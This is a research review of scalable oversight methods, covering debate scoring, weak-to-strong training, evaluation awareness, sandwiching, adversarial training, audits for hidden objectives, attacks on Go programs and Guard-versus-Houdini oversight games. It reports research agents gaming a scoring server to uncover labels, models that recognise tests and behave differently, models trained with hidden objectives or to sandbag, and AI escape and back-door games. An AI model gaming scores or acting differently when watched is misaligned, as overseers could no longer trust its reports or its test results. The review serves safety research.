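The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training soon taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy reached about the same peak as before. An empirical researcher can conclude that the rewards are strong enough to overcome bad instructions. A worst-case researcher would consider this a weak test because an instruction is not a goal that the model would act to protect, and the researchers largely agree. A model whose goal was to pass training and cause harm later could solve every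 mathematics problem correctly.

### Measuring the reward for honesty

All these experiments measure whether the judge, or the model that the judge trains, gets the right answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of whether a scheme encourages honesty. Suppose an AI can choose which answer to defend, and the judge always believes it. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the judge will be right just as often without providing any oversight.

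They propose measuring how much more an AI earns by arguing for the truth. They run the scheme twice on each question, telling the AI to argue for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in the other. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the AI has argued for that. The two need not add up to 1, since they come from different runs. A positive score means that honesty pays better than lying.

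The table compares the two measures for three imaginary schemes, assuming the judge chooses whichever answer seems more likely. The figures 0.8 and 0.6 come from the paper.

| Scheme | p(true) | p(false) | Judge accuracy | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses a side, is right 90 per cent of the time, and the judge always believes it | 1 | 1 | 90 per cent | 0 |
| A coin toss decides which side a single AI defends | 0.8 | 0.6 | 50 per cent | 0.29 |
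| Two AIs debate, and the judge leans towards the truth | 0.7 | 0.3 | 100 per cent | 0.85 |

The judge in the second row sides with whatever the AI says, so it is right only half the time. But the AI earns more reward by telling the truth, so if it learned to choose the side that earns more, it would become honest and the judge would always be right. The judge in the first row is more accurate, but nothing would stop the AI from starting to lie. In the third row, two identical debaters speak at the same time, so the judge sees the same debate in both runs, and a high score means roughly that the judge is accurate.

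Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and calculators for some of the stronger AIs. On a version of the score that can't exceed 2, debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, depending on the number and order of turns, while consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37. But the judge scored 1.24 without help and 1.23 after reading a single argument. The judge was much easier to mislead when it could question a consultant. A large advantage over consultancy, the usual baseline, may therefore be weak evidence that debate helps the judge.

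Honesty was a more successful strategy when debaters were more persuasive, which suggests that debate might keep working as models improve. The researchers caution that this trend is not a guarantee. They also relied on current models to lie convincingly when told to, and did not search for the most misleading argument an AI could give.

The average can hide such an argument even when it turns up. Suppose debate scores 0.85 on each of 99 questions, but on the hundredth the judge gives the lie a probability of 0.9 and the truth 0.1. The score on that question is log 0.1 − log 0.9, or −2.2, but the average falls only from 0.85 to 0.82. If an AI can choose when to lie, the lowest score matters more than the average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest a worst-case version of their measure for this reason, but leave it to future work.

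### Would these experiments have found obfuscated arguments?

The later experiments probably can't show whether obfuscated arguments are a problem in practice. Irving considers them too underpowered for this and wants new datasets that look for such arguments. He also points out that Barnes and colleagues held their debates to a higher standard of effectiveness than some of the later researchers did. Most later researchers fixed the rules in advance and measured an average, instead of revising the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way around them.

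An experiment can also miss obfuscated arguments because it has too few questions. If such an argument were possible on one question in 100, an experiment with 100 random questions would have a 37 per cent chance of including none of these questions. Even if it included one, the debater would still have to find the argument. Obfuscated arguments are even less likely to appear on problems with short, checkable solutions.

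Researchers who favour experiments can fairly reply that failed tests have often changed debate faster than gaps in the theory have. Short debates failed in 2022, and researchers were testing longer ones by 2023. An AI judge was too trusting in one experiment, so the next used a better-calibrated judge. When Bob won by writing too much, Kenton and colleagues limited his words. They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, making Alice number her steps, allowing draws and using a critic that didn't learn, but none of these worked better than the baseline. By contrast, a protocol with a proof against obfuscated arguments came about five years after human debates exposed the problem.

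A protocol with a proof can still need this kind of repair. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained AI agents to play prover–estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but describe their results as a case of misaligned incentives.

But people can repair a fault only if they notice it. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers could see the baseline's accuracy falling only because they had the answers. A word limit also prevents only one way of exploiting the judge, and when the judge was weaker, Bob found others that fit within the limit.

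## What do weak-to-strong results show under each standard?

Weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model not learning the judge's mistakes, whereas debate is meant to correct them. Whether the model learns them depends more on which mistakes the judge makes than on how many.

### The OpenAI experiment

No superhuman model existed to test human supervision on, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model supervise a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure the ceiling, which is the accuracy it reaches with perfect supervision.

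Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as the model trained on correct answers. In a side experiment on recognising images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older network that was right 56.6 per cent of the time. One student reached 60.7 per cent with AlexNet's labels and 63.7 per cent with correct ones, so its score was

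(60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) ≈ 0.58.

A more capable student reached 64.2 per cent accuracy against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) was only 0.42. It was more accurate than the other student but fell further short of its ceiling. PGR measures how much of a student's ability the weak labels brought out, not how often the student is right.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. There were three kinds of task: 22 language benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, in which it had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. The results from 2023 were:

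| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose | A bonus for confident answers raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR fell | Using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
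| Reward modelling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | PGR stayed low | Extra training on the conversations without labels, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence bonus rewards the student for giving its own answer with high confidence, even when that answer differs from the label. On some benchmarks it made little difference or worsened performance, and no method worked well on all three kinds of task. Results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to oversight because RLHF relies on a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further research.

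Another experiment avoided wrong labels by training chess models only on easy puzzles with correct answers. The models improved on average but did no better on the hardest puzzles than before this training.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited training data, Burns and colleagues would expect a student to fit its labels perfectly, repeating every mistake in them and getting a PGR of 0. Their students had limited data but still learned some of the mistakes. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's real accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR on the language benchmarks by 15 percentage points, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find that moment, and developers who have only weak labels don't have them.

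Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for future models. Their students had not learned to predict small language models, whereas a future model trained on huge amounts of human writing will probably be very good at predicting people. It may easily learn to give whatever answer its human supervisor would give.

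"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could copy it. The performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language benchmarks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence bonus. The bonus still helped on several tasks.

Burns and colleagues point out that their experiment may also be too easy because the student's training text probably included people discussing similar questions, whereas a superhuman model may know things that nobody has written down. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, because its students had seen no labelled images before they were trained on AlexNet's labels.

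In other tests, the researchers changed which of the supervisor's labels were wrong but kept its accuracy the same. The student could not predict random errors and largely learned to ignore them, but it soon learned the pattern when the errors fell on the longest questions. Random errors give misleadingly good results, and Burns and colleagues caution that such errors are very unlike the ones people make.

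### When a student provably beats its teacher

Later theorists worked out conditions under which a student must do better than its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that predicts numbers, and measure error by the average squared difference. They prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's labels. The student therefore gains at least as much as it disagrees.

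For example, suppose four rooms are all at 20 degrees, and the student can learn only one temperature for the whole building. The teacher writes down 20, 20, 20 and 24, so its error is 4²/4 = 4. The student fits these labels best with their average, 21. Its misfit to the labels is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3, and its error against the true temperature is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

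Now suppose the teacher writes down 22 for every room. Its error is again 4. The student learns 22, so its error is also 4, the misfit is 0, and the student gains nothing. The student could reproduce this mistake, but it couldn't reproduce the one in the first case because no single temperature fits all four labels.

Developers can calculate the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but using it as a test relies on the theorem's assumption that the correct answer is among those the student could learn. If the rooms were at 19, 19, 21 and 21 degrees and the teacher recorded them correctly, the student would learn 20. Its misfit would be 1, yet it would be worse than its teacher. Charikar and colleagues allow for a student that can get only close to the truth by adding an error term. On a task nobody can check, people would have to assume that this term is small.

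The theorem also assumes that the set of functions the student could learn is convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of any two of its members. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but generally not if it adjusts the whole network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. When the set isn't convex, they study a weighted average of several strong models, and their result has an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

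*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses film reviews to illustrate how a student can avoid learning its teacher's mistakes. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student that starts from a pretrained language model, however, tends to give similar reviews the same label. If the rule mislabels one review but correctly labels many similar ones, this student can't learn the mistake without also getting the similar reviews wrong.

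The condition that mislabelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours is called expansion. Let α be the teacher's error rate, and let c measure the expansion. Roughly, any set containing half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among at least c/2 of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label, and under some further conditions, the theorem says that

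student's error ≤ its disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c).

Suppose the teacher is wrong 20 per cent of the time and the student disagrees with it 15 per cent of the time. If c is 0.8, the student is wrong at most 11 per cent of the time, so it is more accurate than the teacher. If c is 0.4, the limit rises to 23 per cent, so the student may be less accurate than the teacher.

In one experiment, Lang and colleagues found that the student consistently improved on the rule for negative reviews but not for positive ones. On negative reviews containing the key words, the rule was wrong 11 per cent of the time and the student at most 4 per cent in any of five training runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33 per cent of the time and the student as much as 35 per cent. The measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews and only 0.50 for the positive ones. The theory correctly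 guaranteed an improvement only for the negative reviews. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy could have missed this difference.

Measuring expansion requires the correct labels, which developers lack on the tasks where they most need the guarantee. It also requires finding the set of reviews with the fewest neighbours for its size. Lang and colleagues had no practical way to be sure of finding that set, so they trained the student on different samples and used the worst set they found. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on their theorem by examining which training examples create expansion, so that developers could look for more of them.

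Two theoretical papers from 2025 describe conditions under which the method fails. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a simple image network that teaches a slightly more complex one. When data are scarce, the student either beats its teacher or fails by fitting harmful noise, and they derive the amount of data that separates the two outcomes. When data are plentiful, the student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but may get worse if training continues, much as OpenAI's students did. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) assumes that the student already has a hard skill from pretraining and needs the teacher only for an easier, more specialised one. Too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard skill.

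### Errors that someone chooses

These theorems explain why a student can outperform its teacher on ordinary examples, but they don't rule out a model that deliberately makes errors on inputs it selects.

The theorem of Lang and colleagues comes closest to a worst-case guarantee, because it covers every student that fits the labels well enough and answers consistently, however it was trained. But it limits only the average error. For examples the teacher didn't label, the limit never falls below a threshold q, because the expansion condition doesn't cover sets of mistakes smaller than q. If q were 1 per cent, a student could make 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions without violating the guarantee. A more general version of the theorem holds even if every input has a close variant on which the student changes its answer. That is a realistic assumption about neural networks, but an opponent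 could search for those variants.

The theorems also treat the teacher's errors as fixed, but the AI whose work people are judging may influence which errors they make. If the harmful actions in the reviewer's ten blind spots each resemble many that the reviewer correctly rejects, a student trained on the reviewer's verdicts may learn to reject all ten. If they resemble only harmless actions, the student will probably approve them too. The reviewer is equally accurate in both cases, but an AI searching for approval has more to gain from actions of the second kind, because both the reviewer and the student approve them.

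This can happen without any intention to deceive. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do alignment research and aren't trying to sabotage it. They argue that optimisation will still concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also expect many of the mistakes to be unlike human ones, which would make it harder to predict from past experience where reviewers will fail.

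*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) studies a related failure, in which the student is confidently wrong on examples that the teacher also can't judge. It tests four ways of training a student, using two datasets about helpful and harmless replies. The results suggest that variance in the student's answers could be an early warning, and that testing the teacher's blind spots separately helps show whether the student inherited an error or developed its own. Such tests are useful if people can find the blind spots, but an opponent would prefer to exploit those that people haven't found.

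### A truthful student or a human simulator?

Weak-to-strong training fails the worst-case standard because, as the ELK report argues, a human simulator would fit the supervisor's labels at least as well as a truthful student. A student that only simulated its weak supervisor would have a PGR of 0, so a student with a PGR of 0.8 must have learned something else. But it could have learned to simulate someone better informed. People know the correct answers in these tests, so a student that predicts what a well-informed person would say can score as highly as a truthful one. The two differ on questions that even a well-informed person would get wrong, and nobody can calculate PGR on those questions.

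An average can also hide a few important errors. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 per cent of 10,000 questions correctly and the ceiling model answers 90 per cent correctly. Fifty of the questions ask whether someone has tampered with evidence. A student that matches the ceiling model on everything else but gets all 50 of these wrong loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy, and its PGR falls only from 1 to 0.98.

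Burns and colleagues assume they won't face a model that passes every test in order to do harm later. Their plan for using the method assumes that, after pretraining, the model is highly intelligent but has no long-term goals, and so isn't deceiving anyone before weak-to-strong training begins. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, and they want researchers to test it or prepare for its failure.

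An empirical researcher can reply that people should measure whether each student is truthful or a simulator. Burns and colleagues took a first step by counting how often students repeated their supervisor's mistakes. The confidence bonus made students repeat fewer of them, and in a handful of cases the student agreed more often with the truth than with the labels it was trained on. This is hard to explain if students mainly learn to imitate their supervisors.

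A better measurement would have eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model, as Burns and colleagues suggest. The labels would then contain human errors instead of a small model's, and adults could still check the results. Developers could also test how well a model predicts people's mistakes before training it on their labels, because copying the supervisor became a serious problem when the supervisor's answer was easy to find.

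The reply is a strong objection to rejecting the whole method because one bad student could exist, but it is a weaker reason to trust a particular superhuman student, since each of these measurements uses questions that someone can answer. PGR also collapsed when the researchers made copying easy, so a measurement on one generation of models may not hold for the next. Burns and colleagues write that, in addition to high benchmark scores, people will need to understand when and why a method works before relying on it where the stakes are high.

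### AI agents that research weak-to-strong training

PGR measures progress on a vague problem with a single number, which makes it possible to automate the search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 do this search. Two of those colleagues, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had also worked on the OpenAI experiment.

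The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the student was one with four billion. The student had to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction to explore, and could run experiments and share its findings and code with the others. The agents couldn't see the correct answers but could submit the student's predictions to a server that returned a PGR score.

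Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work costing about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the study, agents without separate starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

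The score of 0.97 is not a clean test result, because the agents could submit unlimited predictions and so chose methods by their scores on the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially made the test set a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The best of many attempts on such a set tends to look better than it really is.

Some agents exploited the scoring more directly. One trained models from many random starting points, picked the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also changed the answer to one question at a time and watched whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues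 had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed no more than about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

Success on new tasks is better evidence that the agents found a real improvement. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the human score was about half as high. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. The researchers adjusted each method's settings for the new tasks, so these tests were not entirely independent.

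Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method corrects each label by combining an estimate of how likely the teacher is to be wrong with the student's own prediction. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they didn't elicit the larger model's predictions well enough. They tested only this idea on Sonnet 4, so the result is little evidence about the others.

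Under the empirical-adequacy standard, this method is promising but not ready to use. The transfer to mathematics counts in its favour, and the result on Sonnet 4 is a reason to keep testing. The cheating also led to a practical recommendation to test the agents' ideas on data the agents have never seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed a similar rule in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) by hiding one benchmark from their agents.

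A worst-case researcher would look at what the methods reward. One method, which scored 0.93, rewards students for giving confident answers and keeping the same preference when the two replies swap places. A truthful student would meet both conditions, but so would one that simulates a confident person whose preference doesn't depend on the order. The method can therefore make a student more consistent without making it truthful.

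Wen and colleagues hope that a sufficiently general weak-to-strong method would let people train AI agents on research tasks that have no clear score. The agents could look for such a method on tasks with known answers, then apply it to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues agree that AI researchers will need training on tasks people struggle to judge, and consider generalisation one of the leading ways to do this. But they expect new difficulties there, partly because copies of similar models may make the same mistakes. If so, nine agents agreeing that a method works would be much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent researchers.

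## Can tests be made to stand in for the worst case?

The debate and weak-to-strong experiments mostly measured averages, which a rare failure barely changes. Developers who worry about rare failures can run more tests, or design tests to find them.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

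(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. If people then use the system ten million times, a failure rate at that bound would mean 30,000 failures, though the test results are also compatible with none. To lower the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses, the developers would need 30 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

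The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the 1,000 tests are small variations on 50 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests, which would raise the bound to about 6 per cent. The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If checkers notice only one failure in ten, the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.3.

The tests must also resemble actual use. Suppose a system fails only on documents containing a certain kind of hidden instruction, which appear in one test in 100,000 but one use in 100. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of the 1,000 tests includes such a document, but ten million uses will include about 100,000 of them.

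### Models that recognise tests

The rule can fail even when the tasks are the same, if the system can tell that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in 12 language models. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed these to each model and asked several questions, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They scored each record by the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test.

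The reported measure is AUROC, the chance that a random test record scores higher than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

A model doesn't need to recognise tests perfectly to make the 3/n bound badly wrong. For example, a model might tell tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89, with its scores for the two following bell curves of equal width. Suppose it misbehaves only when its score points so strongly to real use that just one test in 10,000 would reach that score. It then has a 90 per cent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. But it misbehaves in about 2.4 per cent of real uses, which is eight times the upper bound and amounts to about 240,000 failures in ten million uses.

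Real scores may not follow bell curves that far from the average. Li and colleagues also measured only whether models recognise tests when asked, not whether they act on that recognition. They assumed the models answered honestly, and the study's records of real use came from public collections, which may not match any company's own traffic.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes what models do. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes an experiment in which models that reasoned explicitly about being tested took fewer covert actions, and removing this reasoning could make such actions more common. A model may also behave badly in a test because it realises that its actions have no consequences. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested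 too often for the results to be reliable.

### Sandwiching

Oversight proposals are also hard to test because the judge must be unable to check the answers alone, but the researchers need to know whether the judge was right. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who also co-wrote the ELK report, suggested an arrangement that researchers now call sandwiching. They choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of laypeople and experts. The laypeople use an oversight method to try to get good work out of the model without help from the experts, who check the results afterwards. If the results are poor, the researchers change the method and try again.

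Bowman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, built a research agenda around this idea and tried it on two hard question-answering tasks. Participants simply questioned an unreliable model in conversation, and the researchers reported that this worked imperfectly but surprisingly well. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts weak-to-strong training among the methods researchers have tested this way, with a small model in place of the laypeople.

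A test shows that a method helps only if laypeople do better with it than either they or the model would alone. When the model was GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues' participants did not do better with the method than the model did alone.

Sandwiching lets researchers measure oversight before anyone has a superhuman model, but only on questions whose answers experts can check. A method that lets laypeople supervise a model weaker than experts may not let experts supervise a model stronger than any human. As in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, the test may be too easy because the model's training data probably includes what people have written about similar questions. The model in a sandwiching experiment also usually has no incentive to mislead the laypeople, so success is evidence that they can cope with its ordinary mistakes, but not with deliberate attempts to mislead them.

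### Paying people to find failures

Developers can also search for failures directly and train the system on those they find, which is called adversarial training. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at this at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. Christiano had proposed the project, and Shlegeris was one of the researchers.

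The researchers chose a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a second model, the classifier, blocked any continuation in which a character was injured. An injury that got past the classifier counted as a catastrophe. After training the classifier on ordinary examples, they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the results. They first paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would miss. They then had GPT-3 paraphrase those examples. Finally, they gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

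The classifier blocked any continuation to which it gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing an injury, and as a result it rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the first model could write another continuation. A threshold this strict would hurt performance more in a system that can't keep trying until something passes.

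In a test on 100,033 ordinary examples, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the original classifier missed two. It missed three after the first round of adversarial training and two after each of the next two rounds. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the test did not show whether the training had helped.

Contractors did take longer to fool the final classifier. Their average time rose from 13 minutes with the original classifier to 26 with the final one when they used the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't. The injuries that got past the final classifier also tended to be less obvious. In one of the clearest cases the contractors found, a woman jumps to her death and meets her mother in the afterlife, and the new sentence only implies that her father is dead too.

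The final classifier still failed within half an hour of attack, and Ziegler and colleagues found more blatant failures themselves than their contractors had. The time an attack takes depends on the attacker's skill and tools, so it gives no upper limit on the failure rate. It is still useful for comparing two systems, especially when both fail too rarely for random tests to separate them. Estimates based on a model's internal workings might eventually allow such comparisons without anyone having to find a failure.

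### Audits with planted faults

Researchers can test the auditors as well as the system. They train a model to have a known fault, then see whether auditors who haven't been told what the fault is can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in the reward models used for RLHF. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it was trained, and three found the objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applies the idea to models that hide their abilities.

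The result matters because it gives an estimate of how often an audit works, which an audit of an ordinary model can't provide. If auditors examine an ordinary model and find nothing, either it has no fault or they missed it. Suppose one model in five has a hidden objective, and auditors find three quarters of these without ever raising a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance that a model has a hidden objective falls from 20 per cent to

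0.20 × 0.25 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25) ≈ 6 per cent.

If the auditors find only a quarter of the real cases, the chance falls only to 16 per cent.

Three successes out of four give only a very rough estimate of the teams' success rate. Even if the teams were equally likely to succeed, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 19 to 99 per cent. More teams would narrow this interval, but they would all be looking for a fault that a person had thought of and managed to train into a model. A fault that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find, particularly if nobody has imagined that kind of fault. The auditors also knew they were taking part in an exercise, which probably made them look harder than they would after doing many routine audits.

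### Superhuman Go programs

Go programs show that a system can fail badly even when it performs superbly on average. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when the research began, learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries, programs whose only goal was to beat KataGo. Each adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could see the output of the copy's network for any position, but not the network's weights. The first adversary played a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, and won 99.9 per cent of games by tricking it into ending them too early. Training this adversary took 0.13 per cent as much computation as training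 KataGo.

The researchers blocked this trick and repeated the attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it used ten million visits, or steps of its search through possible moves, per move. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and used it against several superhuman programs.

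In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions of this kind to its training, and the program learned to beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved versions. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program from a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness.

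The results depend on the number of visits, because looking further ahead generally helps the defender. Most of the results are from Tseng and colleagues, but the 27 per cent in the third row is from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Program under attack | New attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 91 per cent at 512 visits |
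| The same program | A new ring attack | 65 per cent at 4,096 visits |
| The same program | The same ring attack | 27 per cent at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, also trained on the attacks above | A larger ring | 56 per cent at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | The last adversary in the series | 42 per cent at 65,536 visits |
| The same program | A separately trained ring attack | 81 per cent at 512 visits, but 4 per cent at 4,096 |
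| The vision transformer | A ring attack | 78 per cent at 65,536 visits |

Every defence failed against a new adversary, usually one that used another version of the ring. The defences did make attacks require more computation, and some attacks stopped working when the program searched more, as the 4 per cent in the table shows. But the adversary in the fifth row needed only about a quarter as much computation as the program it attacked.

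Learning to resist any one attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a Go program might become robust if researchers could generate many more kinds of attack, using less computation for each. They also suggest letting the defender keep learning while the adversary tries to exploit it.

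An AI trained against a fixed judge is in much the same situation as the adversary facing a Go program, as Kenton and colleagues saw when their model learned to impersonate the judge. Unlike a Go program, a judge can decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. But this helps only if the judge detects that something is wrong, and the Go programs misjudged ring positions that people find easy.

### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

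Most of these tests measure one system at a time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how success changes as the overseen system gets further ahead of its overseer. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The ratings work like those in chess:

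P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the Guard's rating at the game and H is the Houdini's. Equal ratings give each side an even chance, and a Houdini rated 400 points higher wins ten games out of eleven.

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, for which they use scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assume that a model below some level of ability can't play the game at all, and that above some higher level it gains nothing from further ability. Between these levels, its rating rises in a straight line. If the Guard has general ability g and the Houdini is ahead by Δ, then on the straight part of both lines

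H − G = (a_H − a_G) + (m_H − m_G)·g + m_H·Δ,

where each m is the slope of a line and each a is its height at zero.

The last term is the Guard's disadvantage from the capability gap. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of the same general ability are evenly matched. If the Houdini's slope is 1, a 400-point lead in general ability for the Houdini reduces the Guard's chance of winning from 50 to 9 per cent. If the slope is 0.25, the chance falls only to 36 per cent, and if it is 0, the gap makes no difference. The middle term matters when both sides improve together. Even if the gap stays the same, the Guard gains if its slope is steeper than the Houdini's.

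The researchers measured the slopes in four games between language models:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. Both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers, who were the Guards, improved faster.
- In debate, the Guard is the judge. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. This held for three of the four sets of questions, but on the other one neither side improved much.
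- In the back-door game, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code. The Guard started with an advantage, but its line was nearly flat and the Houdini's was steep.
- In the war game, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while another AI monitors it, and a third model decides what happens. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapers did not.

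The back-door result, which looks the most worrying, arose mainly because the more capable models wrote more back doors that worked. Their working back doors were no better hidden from the Guard than those of the less capable models, so their advantage should shrink once nearly every model can write a working one.

Engels and colleagues also calculated the chance of success when a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the chance was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for back doors and 9.4 per cent for the war game. The options included a single step, so their model implies that one overseer facing the whole gap would do no better. The figure for debate is little better than guessing, which would make the judge right half the time.

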